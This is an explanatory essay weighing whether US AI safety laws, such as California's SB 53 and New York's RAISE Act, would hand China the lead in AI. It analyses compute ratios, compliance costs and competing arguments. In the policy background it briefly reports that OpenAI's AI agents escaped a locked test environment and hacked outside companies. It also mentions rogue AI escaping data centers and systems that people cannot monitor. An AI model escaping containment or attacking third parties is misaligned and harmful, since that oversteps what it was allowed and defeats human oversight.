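# Would a US slowdown for AI safety change who wins the AI race with China?

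## The question and what it depends on

Most of the world's strongest AI models come from companies in the United States and China, and American politicians and executives have described the two countries as being in a race since about 2017. Opponents of AI safety rules in the United States conclude from this that rules that slow American companies will hand the lead to China. President Donald Trump made a brief version of this argument in September 2026, after the heads of several large AI companies asked for a slower pace. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right.

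The argument that US restrictions would help China predates today's AI models. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI."

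A more careful version is that the United States should not regulate AI unless China does too. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) answers this by separating kinds of regulation. Nobody says that America should have waited for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because the act reduces harm at home whatever China does. This is a fair point about whether a rule is worth having, but a worthwhile rule could still make the United States lose its lead, so the claim about the race has to be tested separately.

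The claim is true only if four conditions hold at once. The rules have to slow American companies noticeably. The loss has to be large compared with those companies' lead. China has to keep roughly its old pace while America slows. And whatever America loses has to be what decides the outcome, which is less certain than it may seem.

The proposals have changed a good deal since 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its risks would be manageable (text reproduced by Longterm Wiki). The state laws passed in 2025 were much milder. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for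 catastrophic abilities and report what they find. Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A week later employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 people had signed it by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). By then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier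 capabilities improve without halting development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him. Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The debate was continuing at the end of November, when Amodei published an outline for legislation.

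### Models, compute and the lead

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on compute, meaning chips and their processing capacity, and need more compute to run them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into compute, models and applications. Applications are close to what other writers call deployment, which means using AI in the economy, the state and the military rather than building it. A country can be ahead in models and behind in deployment.

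The lead is the number of months between the best US model and the first Chinese model of equal ability. If an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in September, the lead at that level of ability was eight months. Nobody can measure today's lead until a Chinese model matches the best current US model, so any current figure is partly a forecast.

The lead therefore belongs to the country, not to a company. Suppose two American companies are level and one of them stops work for six weeks. It falls behind its American rival, but the rival carries on and the best American model arrives when it would have anyway, so the United States loses no ground to China. This is one reason to treat a single company's voluntary commitments separately from rules that bind all companies, although both can count as a slowdown.

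Some writers estimate the lead from the compute ratio, which is US compute divided by Chinese compute. The ratio can count all installed chips or only the chips each country adds in a year, and the two are easy to confuse. Alexander puts the ratio of installed compute at about 10. For chips added in 2026, he cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projects a ratio of 31 without chip smuggling and 10 with it.

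Turning a ratio into months requires a figure for how fast training compute grows. If it grows by a factor *g* every year, and one country has *R* times the compute of the other, then

years ahead = log *R* ÷ log *g*

With a ratio of 10, the leading country is one year ahead if compute grows tenfold a year, and two years ahead if it grows a little more than threefold. Alexander's conversion, one to two years for a tenfold advantage, matches that range. The formula assumes that both countries get equally good models from the same compute and devote the same share of their compute to training, and either assumption could be wrong.

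Two more terms concern the speed of progress. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is starting to happen across the industry. He does not think that models can yet build their successors without human intervention, but he expects that they could before long. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. It matters here because how much better the leader's model is depends on the speed of progress as well as the lead in months. An eight-month lead might mean a somewhat better model when progress is steady, but in a fast takeoff it could separate a useful research assistant from a system that no human researcher can keep up with.

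### Four kinds of slowdown

A safety-induced slowdown is any loss of speed at US AI companies caused by safety rules or voluntary safety commitments. People on both sides of the debate use "slowing down" for measures that work quite differently, so an estimate for one measure is little help in judging another.

The mildest kind is an added cost. A law might require a company to test whether its new model can help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. The company hires people to run the tests and sets aside some compute for them. Training starts on the same day as before, on a slightly smaller budget. The formula above gives a rough idea of what this costs in time: if training compute grows fourfold a year, a rule that takes 2 percent of it sets the company back by about five days. (Alexander's figure for the burden of the current state laws is 1 percent of training costs.)

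A one-off delay is easier to see. Anthropic put off its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Once such a delay ends, work continues at its old speed, so the company stays behind by the length of the delay, or perhaps less if its researchers use the time well. Governments can impose this sort of delay too. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, using export control law because, as Garekar points out, the country has no AI-specific safety law. But a ban on selling a finished model holds up customers and revenue and may leave research almost untouched, unlike a ban on training the next one.

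With a lasting cut in speed, the loss grows for as long as the rule stays in force. An example would be a research compute cap, a law that lets a company spend no more than, say, half of its compute on making models more capable. Leicht mentions the allocation of compute as one of the standards that the industry might agree on. Suppose that a cap leaves American companies progressing at nine-tenths of their former speed while China carries on as before. They lose a little over a month each year, and a lead of six months lasts five years. If the cap cuts their speed in half, the same lead is gone in one year. (Halving the research compute need not halve the speed, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.)

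The fourth kind is a limit on using new models for AI research, which makes little sense unless recursive self-improvement is a concern. It is usually a fixed waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models," so other uses can begin at once. Häggström (2026) quotes this wording with some scorn in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

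A 60-day waiting period could delay AI progress by more or less than 60 days. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so the delays add up, but researchers can keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the rule delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months in total. The length of the delay depends on how much of the research AI is doing. If human researchers still did nearly all of it, the rule would cause almost no delay.

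### Comparing the delay with the lead

Take some level of ability that matters, and suppose that without new rules an American company would reach it first and a Chinese company would follow after a gap equal to the lead. Rules push the American date back. They may push the Chinese date back as well. China then arrives first only if

US delay − delay caused in China > lead

Suppose the US leads China by eight months. A five-month US delay would leave it three months ahead. A ten-month delay would put China two months ahead if Chinese companies kept to their schedule. But if the US slowdown also delayed Chinese companies by four months, the US would lose only six months of its lead and still finish first.

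The political argument often leaves out the second term, how much China slows down, but there are decent reasons to keep it. Chinese companies learn from published American methods and can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Alexander thinks that most advances in either country soon reach the other, by diffusion or theft. According to an analysis summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), regulating the American industry would slow China's progress too, because that progress is closely tied to the American pace. China might also slow down by choice. Its foreign ministry dismissed the September proposals as "fearmongering", but Singer expects that Beijing's position may well change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing might instead treat American restraint as an opening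 and spend more, which would make the term negative, and the US would then lose more ground than its own delay suggests.

Of the four kinds of slowdown, added costs and one-off delays can be compared with the lead as fixed numbers, at least for any one model. The size of a lasting cut depends on how far off the important level of ability is, so a rule that looks harmless over one year could put China ahead over ten. The effect of a waiting period depends on takeoff speed. The lead can also shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to safety rules, such as a change in US limits on selling chips to China. The comparison should therefore use the lead at the time when the important level of ability comes within reach.

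### What counts as winning

Even if we knew every number, the comparison would show only which country reaches a given level of AI ability first. Whether that country has won depends on what the race is for, and the people who warn about losing it disagree about that.

Transformer traces one answer to officials and advisers around the Biden administration, who worried that whoever first built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, would gain lasting dominance. This is called a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could stop rivals from ever catching up. On this view, the first to arrive must also stay ahead long enough to use the lead. A rule that cut an American lead from eight months to three might therefore prevent the US from gaining a decisive advantage even if it still arrived first, though three months might be enough if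 AI improves very quickly from that point.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a firm opponent of safety rules, has described victory differently, saying America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". A six-week delay to one model seems unlikely to decide who wins that competition for market share. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the winner would be the country that works new technology into its armed forces fastest. Alexander writes that China also plans to win by putting AI to use quickly, accepting somewhat weaker models for the next decade and counting on getting them into factories, drones and schools while the better American models are used to answer questions from data centers. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for the technology, does not mention artificial general intelligence,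 according to Transformer.

If deployment decides the race, America could win with models a few months behind China's, and could lose even if it kept its whole lead in models. Rules that burden the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, such as the yearly impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, would then be a much greater concern than testing requirements for a handful of frontier developers.

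Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reject both versions. Officials in Washington often ask them who is winning, and Transformer quotes them as replying, "Artificial intelligence is winning". If they are right, a country does not win by being the first to build a system it cannot control, even if it has a long lead.

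## The case that safety rules cost too little to matter

In a November 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave numbers for two of the four conditions: how much safety rules slow American companies, and how that loss compares with their lead. He concluded that the rules then under discussion would cost 1 or 2 percent of a training run. He thought this was too little to affect the race, and small enough that the rules might even help America.

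America has ten times as much installed compute as China, which Alexander thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. To estimate the cost of the safety tests in the state bills, he looked at METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run similar tests, and put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay better than nonprofits. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost.

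People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would instead come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the requirements he expected next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. With a burden of 2 percent in total, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

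### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and how they address that risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, including a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety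 incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

The law does not require companies to get state approval before training or releasing a model, and companies design their own tests. They must describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. They must follow the framework they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Alexander's list of duties also included publishing the model spec, a company's internal document on what its models may and may not do, but the enacted law requires companies to publish only a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

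New York's RAISE Act was a tougher bill when Alexander wrote. It called for regular third-party audits, five years of testing records and a ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models, with fines of $5 million to $15 million, according to Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the audits and the ban and copies California's thresholds and most of its duties. New York's enforcement is stricter than California's. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, a repeat violation can cost $3 million,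 and developers share the running costs of the office that administers the act.

The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. The state has opened registration for developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### From a percentage to a number of days

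A fall in the ratio from 10 to 9.8 is hard to picture, but the formula that relates compute to time can turn it into days. If training compute takes *D* days to grow tenfold, a rule that adds a fraction *c* to the cost of a training run sets the company back by

days lost = *D* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

Alexander's figure of one to two years for a tenfold ratio means *D* is between 365 and 730 days. With a 2 percent cost, log₁₀(1.02) is about 0.0086, so the loss is about 3 to 6 days.

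| Added cost of a training run | Installed compute ratio, adjusted for the cost | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 9.99 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 1% | 9.90 | 1.6 to 3.2 days |
| 2% | 9.80 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.09 | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten costs of 10% each, compounded | 3.86 | 5 to 10 months |

The bottom row shows Alexander's own worst case, in which his estimate is off by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. He grants that together they might change who wins a close race. But he argues that anyone worried about losses of that size should worry first about chip exports to China, which he thinks matter far more.

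Because the formula does not include the size of the American lead, a 2 percent cost shortens that lead by 3 to 6 days whether the United States has ten times China's installed compute or twice as much. If it has only twice as much, the same conversion gives a lead of roughly four to seven months, and six days is still a small part of that. Alexander's argument therefore does not depend on the large compute advantage he starts from. A critic would have to show either that the cost is much higher than 2 percent or that a few days can decide the race.

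The conversion from cost to time depends on how fast training compute grows. If compute only doubled each year, a 2 percent cost would mean a delay of about ten days. The conversion also counts every dollar spent on compliance as a dollar taken from training, which probably overstates the loss. A company with billions in revenue can pay more lawyers without buying fewer chips, and if chips are scarce, the money would not have bought more of them. Compute used for the tests is more directly lost to training.

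The error runs the other way when a rule delays a release. If a company holds back a finished model for two weeks of testing, the release is two weeks late, however little the testers cost. The people Alexander consulted named delay as one of the main burdens, and he included it in the 1 percent. That is reasonable for SB 53, which sets no waiting time. But if a company promises in its framework to finish certain tests before release, the law holds it to that promise and it has to wait for the tests, which might lead a cautious company to promise less.

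### Checking the 1 percent

The cost of a training run is the least certain number in the argument. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of a run just large enough to fall under SB 53 "in the high tens of millions of dollars". *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson 2024), which made an earlier version of Alexander's case, put the cost of training Google's Gemini at $191 million and cited a forecast that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027. Alexander's figure of $25 billion to $75 billion is far higher, but he gives no breakdown, and it may include the construction of data centers that will later serve other models and paying customers.

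If a run costs $1 billion, $25 million of testing is 2.5 percent of that, or a delay of 4 to 8 days. But people at the companies multiplied his estimate by ten, and it is unclear whether they meant the percentage or the dollars. If they meant that the whole burden is 1 percent of training costs, the price of a run does not matter. If they meant ten times the dollars, the burden is $250 million, a quarter of the cost of the run, and the delay is five to ten weeks. This is the least favourable reading of his numbers, and it assumes that a company would spend $250 million to meet its duties under SB 53.

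The earlier estimates of testing costs were lower in dollars but similar as a share of training costs. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) put mandatory testing before release at less than 0.5 percent. Wilson priced a good set of tests at $235,000, or 0.12 percent of Gemini's training cost, and expected the share to shrink as training became more expensive. A year later, Alexander's figures for testing and training were both about a hundred times higher, so the share was nearly the same. Wilson priced a single set of tests, while Alexander used the yearly budgets of two organisations. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that testing's share will shrink as models grow.

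There is little direct evidence of what companies now spend, and most of the numbers are forecasts. Rinehart, who opposed the RAISE Act, had leading language models read the original bill and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He offered these numbers as a warning that supporters play down the cost. Even at $500 an hour, though, the highest estimate comes to $1.4 million, about an eighteenth of what Alexander allowed for testing alone, and that version of the bill still included audits. The method is hardly reliable, given how widely the estimates varied. Conventional estimates may be no better. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls them "notoriously unreliable".

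The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out a July 2025 draft of the bill. Companies' costs could be many times that, but an office of eight people is unlikely to delay many training runs.

The laws themselves must add less than these figures, which all count the full cost of compliance. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already been writing and publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the act adds reporting deadlines, a standard format and the risk of a fine to work they were mostly doing anyway. Opposition to this kind of law has weakened among people who usually distrust regulation. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology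 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Overall, the evidence supports Alexander on the 2025 laws. His 1 percent estimate may be several times too high or too low, but it would have to be at least ten times too low for these laws to set the US back by a month.

### Ways that safety rules might help

Alexander goes further and argues that nobody can yet tell whether safety rules weaken America's position at all. One of his reasons is that security measures that stop a rogue AI from escaping a data center also make it harder for Chinese spies to break in. He calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation.

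A small gain in security would be enough to offset the time lost to safety rules. Suppose that stealing a model's weights would let China make up eight months. A rule that delays America by 3 to 6 days breaks even if it lowers the chance of such a theft by about two percentage points. It is doubtful that SB 53 achieves this, because it sets no minimum standard. The company has to describe how it protects unreleased weights and then do what it described. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, this law would not require the company to report the theft unless someone was hurt. Security rules could still make up for the delay they cause, but that would take a stricter law than the one California passed.

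Alexander's second reason is that safety advocates want chips to carry tags that show governments where they are. The tags would help to monitor any future international agreement and would also make smuggling to China harder. On the projections he cites, ending smuggling would raise the ratio for newly added chips from 10 to 31. If the whole stock of chips shifted in that proportion, the gain would be worth 6 to 12 months by the same logarithm, far more than the cost of testing. The stock would take years of such additions to shift that far, and smugglers would presumably look for ways around the tags. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act deals with chip tracking. His guess that the next demands would cost "maybe another 1%" is also least convincing for tracking, which would place duties on chipmakers and data center operators as well as on a few model developers.

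Third, Alexander argues that governments overreact to catastrophes, and that even a small one involving AI could do to the industry what the September 11 attacks did to aviation. If light rules halve the chance of a near-term catastrophe and add 1 percent to the cost of training, they are probably worth it. The arithmetic again supports his case. If a panic would stop American companies for six months, the rules only have to lower its probability by one or two percentage points to be worth it.

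But the halving is an assumption, and events in 2026 give it little support. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked outside companies that summer. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on kill switches, mandatory outside verification and auditors placed inside companies (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch the same month (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

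One incident cannot show that the law failed to lower the risk, and without the law politicians might have chosen harsher rules. Light rules may nevertheless lead to heavier ones by design. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policies and expects California to need further measures. Rules based on several years of incident reports would probably do less needless damage than rules written in a panic. This claim is more modest than Alexander's and easier to believe.

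Alexander also hopes that American rules would strengthen safety advocates in China, but that depends on how Beijing interprets American behaviour. Wilson adds that testing could make businesses trust AI and use more of it, and that the armed forces would lose nothing because they can get models from companies before public release. The military argument is persuasive for rules that apply only to public release. Wilson supports the claim about trust with surveys and comparisons with aviation and food safety, but these do not show that a testing law would increase the use of AI.

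### Rules the estimate does not cover

Alexander's 2 percent covers the state laws of 2025 and the two demands he expected to follow. One of those demands has already become law in Illinois, which passed an act in mid-2026 that resembles the 2025 laws and adds yearly independent audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). His 1 percent allowance for audits looks ample. For a $25 billion training run, it comes to $250 million, more than ten times his figure for the combined budgets of METR and Apollo. For a $1 billion run, it comes to $10 million, which should still pay for a large audit of whether a company followed its own framework.

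He set aside proposals to pause AI development because most of their supporters want China to stop too. He conceded that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come, perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage. A California senator proposed such rules much sooner, on December 7, 2026, by introducing SB 27, which includes both a research compute cap and a waiting period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and says it could "seriously slow down capabilities progress". A company can absorb a 1 percent cost by raising its budget by 1 percent, but a larger budget does not exempt it from a compute cap or a waiting period.

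## The case that small delays can decide the race

The essayist Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argues that the price of tests and testers is a fair measure of the burden of safety work only if a company can keep that work separate from everything else it does, which he thinks no organisation can do. For example, an engineer can lose three days waiting for an approval that takes a lawyer only an hour.

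Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department. It has around 2,000 people in a company of 80,000, or 2.5 percent of the staff, and is twice as large as before the pandemic. Krishnan believes it slows the business by far more than 2.5 percent. If safety rules work the same way, they would keep slowing AI companies down as well as making each training run more expensive. A company that works 2.5 percent more slowly falls another nine days behind every year.

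But Krishnan does not measure the friction, which would have to slow American companies by a sixth to use up a six-month lead in three years. That is nearly seven times the lawyers' share of Facebook's staff. Those lawyers also handle privacy, advertising and competition law in many countries, a much bigger job than filing the reports that SB 53 requires. Krishnan grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown. One of his readers replied on Strange Loop Canon that the leading companies, with the possible exception of xAI, already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, most of the friction would exist without the law.

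Krishnan also wonders whether the 22-year-old prodigies AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance work. Another reader, with friends across the field, answered that strong researchers mostly want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many of them had moved to Anthropic. Neither offers data. But a researcher who moves from one large American company to another doesn't affect the race with China. The state laws cover all the large developers, so a researcher who wanted to avoid those laws would have to join a small company, go abroad or leave the field.

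The June 2026 ban on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, threatened to shut researchers out. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no way to block them alone, so it shut off both models for everyone, as The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) recounts. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites estimates that 30 to 70 percent of Anthropic's employees are foreign and might stay locked out for longer. Other developers might slow down too, according to the post, because nobody had told them what they could release or even use internally. This was a national security order and had nothing to do with testing costs, but it shows how a measure that costs almost nothing could delay research. The administration that issued it opposes safety rules for fear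 of slowing American companies.

Krishnan's remaining worry is that the rules pile up. Colorado has legislated on discrimination by algorithms, Washington on digital likenesses, Utah on chatbots that don't identify themselves, and California on the disclosure of training data. Alexander's definition of AI safety, at the start of his Astral Codex Ten essay, leaves out concerns such as bias, but a company's lawyers have to deal with all of these laws at once. Later events partly support Krishnan. Illinois has added yearly audits and a California senator has proposed a cap on research compute, although New York weakened its act before it took effect.

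### Friction in drugs, aviation and finance

Krishnan cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the September 11 attacks and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as cases where sensible rules kept growing. He gives no figures for any of them, and he suggests in passing that the example of drug companies may support Alexander's view.

The best-known measurement is of drug regulation. Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the change. Later economists attributed some of that decline to other causes, but few people doubt that the approval process delays drug companies by years.

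The comparison is flawed because drug companies and aircraft makers lose time waiting for permission, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate for each new airliner. Their experience would be good evidence about a licensing system for AI. Banking after 2008 is closer to what Krishnan has in mind, since much of the burden there is reports, internal controls and the staff to manage them. But the new rules came with a financial crisis that would have made banks more cautious anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the rules caused.

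Krishnan concludes that the indirect costs of compliance "dominate direct costs". That may well be right, and Alexander's own informants thought the total was ten times the cost of testing. But nobody has shown that the total cost of complying with reporting laws like California's is large enough to cause months of delay.

### Krishnan's decision tree

Whether a delay matters depends on what kind of race it is. Krishnan drew a decision tree to show this, with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The first question is whether recursive self-improvement happens. If it does, he assumes that the first country to reach superintelligence wins for good, and asks whether China is close behind. If it does not, he asks whether models or applications decide the winner. The tree has eight endings:

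| Recursive self-improvement | The race | Last condition | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Close | Rules slow companies noticeably | Disastrous |
| Yes | Close | Rules add a small overhead | Irrelevant |
| Yes | Durable US lead | Model quality matters most | Tolerable, perhaps even a six-month delay |
| Yes | Durable US lead | Deployment matters most | Possibly irrelevant |
| No | Models decide | US compute advantage lasts | Almost free |
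| No | Models decide | China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| No | Applications decide | Rules slow deployment | Serious, a "compliance morass" |
| No | Applications decide | Rules affect only models | Irrelevant |

The disaster in the first row requires AI that speeds up its own development, a close race, and rules that noticeably slow American companies. Krishnan and Alexander disagree about whether the rules would slow companies that much, so someone who accepts Alexander's estimate would expect the outcome in the second row, where the rules do no harm. In the seventh row, the damage comes from rules that make hospitals, banks and software firms slower to use AI, and it can happen without superintelligence. Krishnan thinks Colorado's law shows that this is already happening.

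Krishnan writes that Alexander's argument holds in only a few parts of the tree. But by Krishnan's own labels, the rules do little or no harm at six of the eight endings. That count is weak evidence for either side, because some endings are much more likely than others.

Krishnan tried to estimate likelihoods with a simulation. He took five uncertain variables: takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), the number of companies at the frontier, the effect of rules on speed, and the time China needs to catch up. Each has four possible values, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible worlds. He then asked Claude to simulate them using whatever priors, or starting probabilities, seemed sensible. The large number of worlds adds no evidence. If the five variables are independent, the probability of every world follows from just 15 guesses, three for each variable,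 and Claude supplied those guesses. Krishnan says he doesn't claim the result is accurate, and that a change in one variable might affect another. The simulation does support his point that the answer isn't obvious.

His remarks about the stakes make a better case for worrying about small delays. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, he writes, losing means ending up like Europe, which is "not that bad". If it turns out to be godlike, losing is permanent. A short delay could then matter even if it probably won't change who wins, because nobody knows in advance how long the US lead will be when it counts. If the lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to two years, a six-day delay would give China first place about 0.8 percent of the time, and a five-week delay about 5 percent. Someone who thinks defeat is permanent could reasonably refuse a 0.8 percent risk, unless the rule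 causing the delay also lowers the risk of some other permanent disaster by at least as much.

Krishnan also doubts that China will keep focusing on applications, a focus that gives Alexander some reassurance about the race. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing has a record of moving huge sums quickly into industries it considers strategic. Krishnan therefore calls China's lack of interest in artificial general intelligence "an unstable parameter". The chance that China will change course is a good reason not to base a permanent rule on its present strategy. It matters less for a rule that Congress or a state can repeal, though Krishnan would reply that such rules seldom go away.

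### The argument in Washington

The political version of this case is shorter, and the people who make it rarely say which scenario they have in mind. When reporters in Ireland asked Trump about a slowdown in September 2026, he said "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also suggested winning would help with the risks. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the call he dismissed had come from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the American models in the race. Garekar reported that Trump and his allies considered the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

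House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). He was talking only about a moratorium, though Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, presented the remark as a warning about regulation in general. Two days later Johnson said that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Those are roughly the rules whose cost Alexander put at 2 percent, so he and Johnson hardly disagree on modest rules.

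"The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June, ranking it above safety and job losses, as Seth reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made nearly the same claim in an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes. Bessent also argued that China is willing to discuss AI only because America is ahead. If so, a smaller lead would weaken the American position in talks that might make both countries safer. By November he expected those talks to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so he evidently does not see testing as a threat to the lead. One of Trump's 2026 executive orders set up a voluntary review in which developers can give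 federal agencies up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains. A company that used the full 30 days could delay a release by more than Alexander's estimate for all the state laws together.

David Sacks, now co-chairman of a White House council on science and technology, told the AI executives that they could slow down whenever they liked. Superville and Tang reported that he wrote that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could "agree not to build it". Johnson similarly said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm that AI products cause, instead of an approval system.

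This is hard to reconcile with a fear of losing to China. If the leading American companies all agreed to slow down, the country would lose as much of its lead as it would under a law with the same effect. Sacks may have been calling their bluff, believing they would never do it. If not, his objection, and perhaps Johnson's, is mainly to government control of the industry. That is a respectable objection, but it has little to do with China. Liability would also still subject companies to the friction that Krishnan describes, since the threat of unpredictable lawsuits is one reason companies have large legal departments.

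### Superintelligence or ordinary rivalry

The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down, and describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. It predicts that AI rewriting its own code will shrink the time between innovations "from months to literally seconds". At that speed, a lead of a few days would be enormous. But the article also warns that people may be unable to understand, monitor or influence the resulting systems, which makes it less clear what a country would gain by building them first.

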